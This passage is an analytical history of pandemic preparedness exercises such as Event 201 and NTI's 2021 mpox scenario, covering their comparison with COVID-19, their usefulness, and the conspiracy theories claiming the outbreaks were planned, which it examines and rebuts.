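On 28 January 2019 Inglesby ran an adapted version of Clade X for a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the think tank that had helped to organise Dark Winter. The players included three serving members of Congress (Brooks, Representative Ami Bera and Senator Todd Young) and Robert Kadlec, the health department's head of preparedness. CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019) records that the players spent much of the discussion afterwards on renewing the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the main federal law on the subject. Congress renewed the law that June, though it was due for renewal anyway.

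### Event 201

The center held Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation on 18 October 2019 at the Pierre hotel in New York. The exercise lasted three and a half hours. Its name refers to the roughly 200 epidemics that occur each year, any of which might become the next pandemic. Ryan Morhard, who led the exercise for the Forum, thought world leaders were not taking the threat seriously.

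The 15 players formed what Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts* calls a "Pandemic Emergency Board", which advised governments and companies. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* page lists them all. Seven worked for companies or their foundations:

- Latoya Abbott, of the hotel group Marriott;
- Brad Connett, of the medical supplier Henry Schein;
- Matthew Harrington, of the public relations firm Edelman;
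- Martin Knuchel, of Lufthansa;
- Eduardo Martinez, of the UPS Foundation;
- Hasti Taghi, of a large media company;
- Adrian Thomas, of Johnson & Johnson.

George Gao directed the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, and Stephen Redd was a deputy director of its American counterpart. Avril Haines had been deputy director of the CIA, and Jane Halton had run Australia's health and finance departments. Lavan Thiru represented Singapore's central bank in New York. Chris Elias came from the Gates Foundation and Sofia Borges from the UN Foundation. Timothy Evans came from McGill University and had previously spent six years at the World Bank.

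The fictional disease, CAPS, came from a coronavirus that passed from bats to pigs to people on Brazilian farms. The designers modelled it largely on SARS, the coronavirus disease that had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, but they let people with mild symptoms spread CAPS in the community. The virus spread rapidly in crowded districts of South American cities, then reached Portugal, the United States and China through air travel. Some countries controlled it at first, but travellers kept bringing it back until every country had lost control. A fictional antiviral drug helped patients but did little to limit the spread.

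*Event 201 Model* (Rivers, 2019) explains how the center calculated the numbers. The model started the epidemic in one South American city, then introduced between one and four infected travellers into each of 300 large cities around the world, at an increasing pace. It simulated each city separately, with its own transmission rate. The rates ranged from 1.1 to 2.6 and averaged 1.7. Half of the people infected had a mild illness and recovered. The other half had a severe illness, and on average 14 per cent of them died, so the overall fatality rate was 7 per cent.

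At that rate, 65 million deaths imply about 930 million infections, or roughly an eighth of the world's population. The total is surprisingly low for a disease to which nobody is immune because the exercise reported only on the cities in the model, so Rivers calls the figures conservative. But she also points out that they assume the epidemic's course does not change, which pushes them up, because people in a real outbreak alter their behaviour and slow it down. The 65 million is best read as the toll in large cities if control fails and people carry on as before.

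After news clips and briefings, the players held four discussions. The first was about vaccines, drugs and other medical supplies, and the second was about travel and trade. In the scenario for the third, on finance, donors gave $100 billion, mostly from their aid budgets, while supporting health systems would cost an estimated $400 billion (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2019). Donors had spent about $6 billion on the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. The fourth discussion was about communication. In its briefing paper, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2019) warned that governments had few ways to control misinformation, so they might turn to "potentially draconian methods".

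The three partners later published seven recommendations:

1. Governments, international organisations and businesses should plan in advance how to use companies' logistics, distribution and social media networks in a pandemic.
2. They should enlarge international stockpiles of vaccines and drugs, so that poorer countries receive supplies even if richer ones are reluctant to share.
3. Countries and transport companies should work together to keep travel and trade going.
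4. Governments should spend more on developing vaccines, treatments and tests, and on the capacity to manufacture them quickly.
5. Businesses should recognise what a pandemic would cost them and press for better preparation.
6. International organisations should give priority to reducing economic damage, with emergency money for essential parts of the economy.
7. Governments and companies should develop ways to combat false information before the next pandemic, and media companies should promote authoritative messages and suppress false ones.

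The second recommendation addresses a problem that Atlantic Storm's leaders failed to solve, which was how to share vaccine without an existing system for doing so. The seventh is the most questionable because it assumes that the authorities will be right. Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* that some European pandemic plans advised against wearing masks, a practice that soon became common. A company that suppressed messages contradicting those plans would have suppressed good advice.

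### Event 201 and COVID-19

China reported an outbreak of pneumonia in Wuhan at the end of December 2019, about ten weeks after Event 201. The resemblance between the exercise's fictional coronavirus and the real one later contributed to claims of foreknowledge, but the two pandemics differed in most details.

| | Event 201 | First 18 months of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bats to pigs to people, in Brazil | First reported in Wuhan, China; origin still disputed |
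| Deaths | 65 million | About 4 million registered; the true toll was higher |
| Travel limits | Organisers advised keeping travel and trade open | Many countries closed their borders |
| Vaccine timing | None possible in the first year | First authorisations after about 12 months |
| Economic loss | Global economy in free fall; turmoil forecast for years, perhaps a decade | Deep world recession in 2020, then a partial recovery |
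| Misinformation | A serious threat with few means of control | Widespread from the first months |

The largest difference is in deaths. According to Rietveld and colleagues, registered COVID-19 deaths reached 6 million only in March 2022, after 27 months. They also cite an estimate by *The Economist* that the true number was close to 17 million, which is still only about a quarter of the toll in Event 201. COVID-19 killed a much smaller share of the people it infected, and people changed their behaviour, as Rivers had said they would in a real outbreak.

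The exercise came closer on vaccines and the economy. CEPI's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026) acknowledges that the first COVID-19 vaccines arrived in record time but too late to prevent devastating harm. Halton, one of the Event 201 players, chairs CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccines against emerging diseases. Rogers and Ma (2024), in *Modern Pandemics*, estimate that the initial blow to world economic growth was about four standard deviations worse than in the average past pandemic. The head of WHO was already warning of an "infodemic" of misinformation in February 2020, according to the de Beaumont Foundation's *Health Communications and COVID-19*.

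Testing was the clearest omission. In Clade X, the CDC had developed a test by the first meeting, so the players could turn to other matters. In February 2020, the test kits the real CDC sent to public health laboratories did not work, and federal regulators did not let some laboratories use their own tests until 29 February. Event 201's fourth recommendation covers the need for more tests, but none of the exercise's four discussions was about testing. The recommendations also do not mention contact tracing, isolation or closing schools. Clade X did better here, since its September briefing described closed schools, people working from home and a rush for masks.

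The designers also assumed that leaders would listen to their health agencies. Scientific American found that no exercise had explored what would happen if the White House sidelined its own. In the Event 201 scenario, every country eventually lost control of the virus, but by August 2020 Taiwan had recorded only seven deaths, and New Zealand, which had closed its border, had also contained the virus. New Zealand's success weakens the case for the recommendation to keep travel going. The recommendation was right that closures are costly and often leak, but an island that acted early could still benefit from one.

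### Do exercises improve preparedness?

Event 201 cannot fairly be judged by how unprepared governments were in early 2020, because its recommendations were still being researched on 5 December 2019 and nobody had time to carry them out. There was more time to act on Clade X and the earlier exercises. Inglesby told Scientific American that Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm, together with the attacks of 2001, encouraged Congress to act, and that the results included the 2006 preparedness law. But Scientific American concluded that the exercises had not led policymakers to prioritize the public health system or to pay for improving it.

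In 2019, the US health department ran its own exercise, Crimson Contagion, in which a new influenza virus infected 110 million Americans. According to the report that followed, the department lacked both clear authority to lead the response and the money to carry it out. These weaknesses were still there when COVID-19 arrived. Such weaknesses are hard to find by other means. That same year, the Global Health Security Index, which the center helped produce, ranked the United States as the best-prepared country in the world.

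Crimson Contagion simulated influenza. According to Rietveld and colleagues, so did most of the pandemic exercises that many countries ran before COVID-19, and this may have left officials less ready for other viruses. A 2019 Dutch exercise for an influenza epidemic dealt largely with communication and coordination between managers, and participants later called it totally incomparable to the real pandemic. The British government had also held coronavirus exercises, but it based its early response on influenza rather than on what those exercises had taught.

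Studies of exercises have mostly relied on assessments by participants and organisers, which are easier to collect than measures of preparedness. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie ran 31 exercises with American state and local health departments between 2003 and 2006. The lessons they published in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (2007) came from participants' self-assessments, evaluation forms and after-action reports, which are the organisers' own accounts. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that participants in Asia, the Middle East and Africa said exercises had raised awareness, helped them to evaluate their plans and built relationships across borders. They also wanted more practical work. *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings* describes an exercise in Toronto, where care-home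 staff rated their own knowledge and readiness by answering the same 12 questions before and after it.

These answers are useful, especially about relationships, which participants are well placed to judge. But people who have just spent a day discussing an outbreak will feel more prepared for one, even though they may not handle it any better.

A comparison with similar people who did not take part would help show whether the exercise made a difference. Redd sat on the Event 201 board four months before his agency sent out the faulty tests, but this does not show that the exercise was useless, because there was no equivalent agency whose officials had not taken part. Taiwan's success does not prove that exercises work either. Its government held outbreak exercises every year after SARS killed more than 70 people there, but it also reorganised its emergency response, and its officials remembered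 a real epidemic. J. Stephen Morrison of CSIS, who described the Taiwanese programme to Scientific American, doubted whether simulations alone could produce the same commitment.

Researchers could run a fair trial of exercises in local health departments. They would randomly choose which departments hold an exercise this year and which wait until next year, then have outsiders score both groups in an unannounced drill. This method does not work for a national cabinet, because each country has only one.

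## 2020 to 2026: claims that outbreaks were planned, and the exercises held since

On 17 January 2020, less than three weeks after China reported the outbreak in Wuhan, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) and its two partners published Event 201's recommendations as a joint call to action. Within a week, people online were citing the exercise as evidence that its organisers had known about the new virus. This was a foreknowledge claim, a claim that an exercise shows its organisers knew of, or planned, a later real outbreak.

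Gregory and McDonald, in *Trail of Deceit*, found the earliest example in a 22 January post on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories, which combined October's news reports about the exercise with new reports from China. Alex Jones's website InfoWars then spread the story under a headline that presented the exercise's 65 million fictional deaths as a prediction by the Gates Foundation. Below the headline, InfoWars alleged that the foundation had funded the owner of a patent on the virus. The patent covers a weakened coronavirus for vaccinating chickens, according to FactCheck.org's article *New Coronavirus Wasn’t ‘Predicted’ In Simulation*. The foundation had given money to the patent's owner, the Pirbright Institute in Britain, but not for that work.

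The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied on 24 January. In its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), it denied making any prediction in the exercise and added that the new outbreak was not expected to kill 65 million people. It also said that the inputs to the exercise's model were "not similar" to the new virus. This was a bold claim, because nobody yet had good estimates of how deadly the virus was.

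The claims kept spreading after the reply. Slashdot's *The Most Widespread COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories Target Bill Gates* quotes a *New York Times* article with figures from Zignal Labs, a media analysis company. From February to April 2020, theories about Gates and the virus received 1.2 million mentions on social media and television, a third more than the next most common conspiracy theory. In May, tens of millions of people watched "Plandemic", a short film of false claims about the pandemic, before the platforms removed it. Its 75-minute sequel, released in August 2020, referred directly to Event 201. Funke (2020), in *Fact-checking ‘Plandemic 2’*, quotes the film's maker, Mikki Willis, as saying that Gates "knew it was coming". Willis also cited a 2017 talk in which Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease official, expected a "surprise outbreak" under the Trump administration.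 Fauci had been describing the many outbreaks of his career and did not name a coronavirus.

### How many people believed it

In June 2020 the Pew Research Center asked 9,654 American adults about the theory that powerful people had intentionally planned the outbreak. Schaeffer (2020) reports in *A look at the Americans who believe there is some truth* that 71 per cent had heard of it. A quarter thought it was definitely (5 per cent) or probably (20 per cent) true. The share was 34 per cent among Republicans and those who leaned Republican, and 18 per cent among Democrats and those who leaned Democratic.

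Schaeffer also reports that belief in the theory ranged from 48 per cent among people with no more than a high school diploma to 15 per cent among those with a postgraduate degree. These figures are too high if only a quarter of all adults believed it, so they probably cover only people who had heard of the theory, about a third of whom believed it.

"Plandemic" cannot explain most of this belief. The Pew Research Center found that only one American in ten had seen the film, so at least three-fifths of those who believed the theory had not. The survey did not ask about Event 201, which some believers may never have heard of.

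Politicians also took up the claim. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent opponent of vaccination, discussed Event 201 with the comedian Theo Von in December 2021. According to Science Feedback's *Event 201 isn’t evidence that authorities knew or planned the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), Kennedy claimed that officials knew the pandemic had begun or was about to begin. He later became US health secretary and still held that office in November 2026, when Gliadkovskaya reported on his department's priorities in *Restoring trust* (2026).

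Ron Johnson, a Republican senator from Wisconsin, went further in an interview with Fox Business, apparently in 2023. "This is all pre-planned by an elite group of people," he said, and mentioned Event 201 in the next sentence, according to Mediaite's *Ron Johnson Wildly Claims An ‘Elite Group of People’ ‘Preplanned’ Pandemic Response*. A transcript on PolitiQuote's *Ron Johnson* page shows that he cited the exercise again on the DarkHorse podcast and also referred to Kennedy's book. His office's *Sen. Johnson Joins Bret Weinstein on the DarkHorse Podcast* (2024) dates the appearance to December 29, 2024.

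### Timing, virus and sponsors

An argument for foreknowledge can be made from accurate facts, without the patent or the film. Ten weeks before China reported the outbreak, a group of influential people rehearsed a coronavirus pandemic, at a time when most exercises used influenza. One of the sponsors funds vaccines, and the head of China's disease control agency took part. These facts are evidence of foreknowledge only if they would have been unlikely without it.

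The choice of a coronavirus is the easiest part to explain, because an organiser who wanted a plausible new respiratory disease had only a few virus families to choose from. SARS had killed 774 people in the 2003 outbreak, and a second dangerous coronavirus, MERS, appeared in 2012. Scientists knew that bats carried many more coronaviruses that nobody had studied closely. The center had already written a coronavirus scenario in 2017, and the British government had also held coronavirus exercises.

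An exercise can fall shortly before an outbreak by chance, even if the timing looks strange. If organisers hold an average of r exercises a year, at random times independent of one another and of outbreaks, an average of r/4 fall in any three-month period. The chance that none falls in the three months before an outbreak is then e^(−r/4), so the chance that at least one does is 1 − e^(−r/4).

| Exercises a year (r) | Chance of at least one in the three months before an outbreak |
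|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 8 | 86% |

The chance of an exercise falling in the three months before the outbreak depends on which exercises count. The center held four in the 18 years from Dark Winter to Event 201, or about 0.22 a year, which gives a chance of only 5 per cent. But people looked for a suitable exercise only after the outbreak, and they could have picked one held by another organization. In 2019 alone, CSIS reran Clade X, the US health department held Crimson Contagion, the Dutch held their influenza exercise and NTI simulated a flu-like virus. With Event 201, that makes at least five, and at five a year the chance is 71 per cent. If only one in five involves a coronavirus, the chance of a coronavirus exercise in those three months is 22 per cent, so the timing of Event 201 is not a remarkable coincidence.

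NTI was also developing an exercise in 2019, which it held at the Munich Security Conference in February 2020. If it had held the exercise two months earlier, people could have cited it almost as easily to support the claim that the outbreak was planned.

Full Fact's *Event 201 didn’t predict the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) points out that similar outbreaks had not followed earlier exercises. No smallpox epidemic followed Dark Winter or Atlantic Storm, and nothing like the Clade X virus appeared after 2018. The anthrax letters did follow Dark Winter within three months, and someone who believes the outbreaks were planned could count them as a second match by overlooking the difference between anthrax and smallpox. Loose matches like this are more likely to occur by chance than close ones.

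The shared sponsors are weak evidence that the pandemic was planned. A foundation that spends heavily on infectious disease would pay for both vaccines and pandemic exercises whether or not it knew of a particular virus. There are reasonable objections to how much influence one private foundation has over global health, but they would be just as strong if COVID-19 had never happened. George Gao's presence is also easy to explain, since a board simulating a global pandemic would want someone from China's disease control agency.

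The claim is also hard to reconcile with the timeline. Full Fact notes that the first known cases date from December 2019, though unpublished data suggested that some people had caught the virus in November. Exercises take months to prepare. NTI, for example, consulted its experts three months before its 2021 exercise. If Event 201 took as long, its organisers would have needed to know about the virus by July, well before anyone is known to have had it. A laboratory accident would not support the claim either, because the organisers could not have planned an exercise around an accident that had not yet happened. The claim therefore requires a deliberate release, and neither the exercise nor its sponsors' funding is evidence of one. People planning such a release would also have had little reason to livestream the rehearsal, or to publicise it again once the disease was spreading.

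### NTI's 2021 exercise

On 17 March 2021, a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, NTI and the Munich Security Conference held an online exercise about a fictional strain of monkeypox, now called mpox. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded the exercise. *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac, 2021) describes it.

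Nineteen people took part, including the two co-chairs: former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz of NTI and Wolfgang Ischinger of the conference. Sam Nunn, a founder of NTI, and Margaret Hamburg had played in Dark Winter, while George Gao and Chris Elias had played in Event 201. Other participants included Michael Ryan, head of WHO's emergencies programme; John Nkengasong, head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention; Jeremy Farrar, head of the Wellcome Trust, a large British research foundation; Beth Cameron of the US National Security Council; and Izumi Nakamitsu of the UN's disarmament office. Executives from Johnson & Johnson, Merck KGaA and a company that makes DNA to order also took part.

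Participants watched short news videos and discussed them in three rounds, called moves, followed by a roundtable. The scenario covered about 18 months after a fictional attack on 15 May 2022.

| Stage | Date in the scenario | Cases | Deaths | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 5 June 2022 | 1,421 | 4 | International warnings |
| Move 2 | 10 January 2023 | 70 million | 1.3 million | When governments should act; medical supplies |
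| Move 3 | 10 May 2023 | 480 million | 27 million | Oversight of biological research |
| Roundtable | 1 December 2023 | 3.2 billion | 271 million | Money for preparedness |

The disease first appeared in Brinia, an invented country of 250 million people, during a national holiday when many people were travelling. Existing vaccines did not work against it. In the third move, participants learned that terrorists from neighbouring Arnica had caused the outbreak with a virus from a poorly supervised laboratory, and that it had spread much further than the terrorists intended.

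Deaths were 0.3 per cent of cases at the first move, 1.9 per cent at the second, 5.6 per cent at the third and 8.5 per cent at the end. This share could rise without the virus becoming more deadly, because while an epidemic is growing fast, most patients have only recently fallen ill, and those who will die have not yet done so. One participant warned against relying on early death counts for this reason. There were four deaths in June, too few to show a government how serious the disease was.

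Yassif and colleagues therefore urged governments to act on a "no-regrets" basis. Each government would decide in advance which signs should trigger masks, limits on gatherings, mass testing and extra hospital capacity, and accept some false alarms. In the scenario, which illustrated this with two more invented countries, Dranma acted early and had far fewer deaths than Cardus, which kept its economy open and played down the virus. The designers wrote both outcomes, so the comparison is not evidence for the advice. The participants had better evidence from COVID-19, in which some poorer countries that acted early had done better than richer ones that delayed.

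They agreed less about supplies. Some wanted to stockpile durable goods such as masks, while others preferred to pay manufacturers to keep production lines ready. Like Event 201's organisers, most did not favour closing borders. They all wanted to reform WHO's main alert, the declaration of a public health emergency of international concern. It has no intermediate level, so officials tend to wait until they are sure.

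NTI made five recommendations after the exercise:

- WHO should issue graded public alerts, and the UN should have a new mechanism to investigate outbreaks of unknown origin.
- Governments should adopt plans with triggers for early action.
- An international body should work to reduce the risks of accidents and misuse in biological research.
- Donors should create a fund of at least $10 billion a year for ten years to help countries prepare.
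- The UN secretary-general should convene a panel on medical supply chains.

Some of what NTI recommended has since happened. The World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund in 2022, though with less than $2 billion in initial pledges. In 2024 WHO's member states agreed to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", to their rules, and NTI launched an international biosecurity organisation, IBBIS, in Geneva. The exercise deserves only modest credit, because a G20 panel had also asked for much more money, and Hamburg's foreword describes the research body, the investigation mechanism and the fund as projects that NTI was already pursuing. The participants did not help write the recommendations, and NTI did not ask for their endorsement.

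### The real mpox outbreak

In early May 2022, countries where mpox did not normally occur began reporting cases. On 19 May, links to NTI's report appeared on Twitter, 4chan, Reddit, Telegram and Facebook, according to Tech Policy Press. A TikTok video blaming Bill Gates for the outbreak gained almost 300,000 views in a weekend. The *New York Post* called the exercise "eerily" similar to the real outbreak, and Logically Facts found people sharing its article alongside claims that the virus was engineered or planned. In Hong Kong, HKBU Fact Check (2022) examined a Facebook post alleging that NTI had predicted an outbreak for 15 May.

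This coincidence is odder than Event 201's. The exercise had taken place 14 months earlier, so the calculation about exercises held shortly before an outbreak does not apply. Instead, the disease and the date in the scenario matched the real outbreak. Scenario writers usually choose a date in the near future, and Dark Winter's first meeting was set 18 months ahead. If NTI could have picked any week in a two-year period in which a real mpox outbreak was going to begin, the chance of choosing a date within two weeks of the real one, before or after, would be about 4 per cent. The chance of also getting the disease right is smaller, and there is no good way to calculate it.

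NTI replied that the match was "purely a coincidence". Its advisers had suggested several pathogens, and it chose monkeypox partly because the virus differed from the one that causes COVID-19 and would give participants something new to discuss. The risk was also well known. Nigeria had had an outbreak since 2017, and Britain and the United States had found cases in 2021.

The two outbreaks had little else in common. By 10 August 2022, WHO had counted 27,814 laboratory-confirmed cases and 11 deaths, according to Full Fact's *Monkeypox simulation event doesn’t mean outbreak was planned*. That is about one death for every 2,500 cases, compared with one for every 12 by the end of the exercise. NTI said it had seen no compelling evidence that anyone had engineered the real virus. If the exercise had been a plan, the plotters would have taken the great risk of publishing the date of their attack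 in advance, then released a far milder disease than the one they had described.

### Scenarios set in 2025

Two of the center's other scenarios drew the same accusation. *The SPARS Pandemic* (2017) was a written story for training public health communicators, not an exercise with players. In it, a new coronavirus appears in St. Paul, Minnesota, in 2025 and spreads until 2028. After COVID-19 began, people shared the document online as a plan for the real pandemic, even though its virus started in a different country and six years later than the real one.

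Catastrophic Contagion, the center's 2022 exercise, featured a fictional enterovirus that was especially dangerous to children. The scenario was set in 2025, and people soon claimed in online posts that it was the next planned pandemic.

Unlike the claim about Event 201, these two claims could be checked by waiting. Neither kind of pandemic had occurred by the end of 2025. No pandemic followed NTI's 2022 exercise either, in which a fictional pandemic killed more than 120 million people.

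The idea remains attractive despite such failures. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *China and Russia Held Plague Drill Weeks Before Viral Post* (2026) linked an August exercise, whose scenario included an imported case of plague, to a post on X warning of possible lockdowns in three Chinese provinces. Rumours were also circulating about a death in the Russian city of Irkutsk. Rasmussen (2026), in *The Plague That Never Wasn’t*, reports that Russia told WHO the patient had died of pneumonia of unknown cause. Russia said the region had no officially reported plague cases and denied a laboratory accident. Its statements do not prove that there was no plague or accident, but the exercise is not evidence of plague in either country.

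### What the organisers did about it

Both organisations responded publicly and left their documents online. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security added a notice at the top of its Event 201 page stating that the scenario and the model's inputs were fictional and that the exercise is a resource for training officials. NTI's page for *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* links to questions and answers about the mpox outbreak.

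The notices are accurate, but they rebut a claim that few believers make. Someone who thinks Event 201 was a rehearsal already accepts that its scenario was fictional. Figures on how often organisations hold such exercises, and how rarely an outbreak follows, would address the suspicion more directly.

It is hard to tell whether the corrections worked. Fact-checkers rejected the claim in 2020, but *Recycled claim is still false* (Settles, 2022) rebutted it again in August 2022, after a two-year-old clip of the rapper Pitbull calling Event 201 a "rehearsal" returned to Twitter. Johnson's interviews came later still. The corrections did not end the claim, but more people might have believed it without them.

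There is somewhat better evidence that restricting a film reduces its audience. The platforms were prepared for the second "Plandemic" film. Facebook blocked links to it and Twitter attached a warning, and Funke found that it drew far fewer views than the first. The sequel was also much longer and no longer a novelty, so the restrictions may not fully explain its smaller audience. They would also have looked like confirmation to anyone who already suspected a plot, because Event 201's organisers had recommended that media companies suppress false messages in a pandemic, and the film accused those organisers of planning one.
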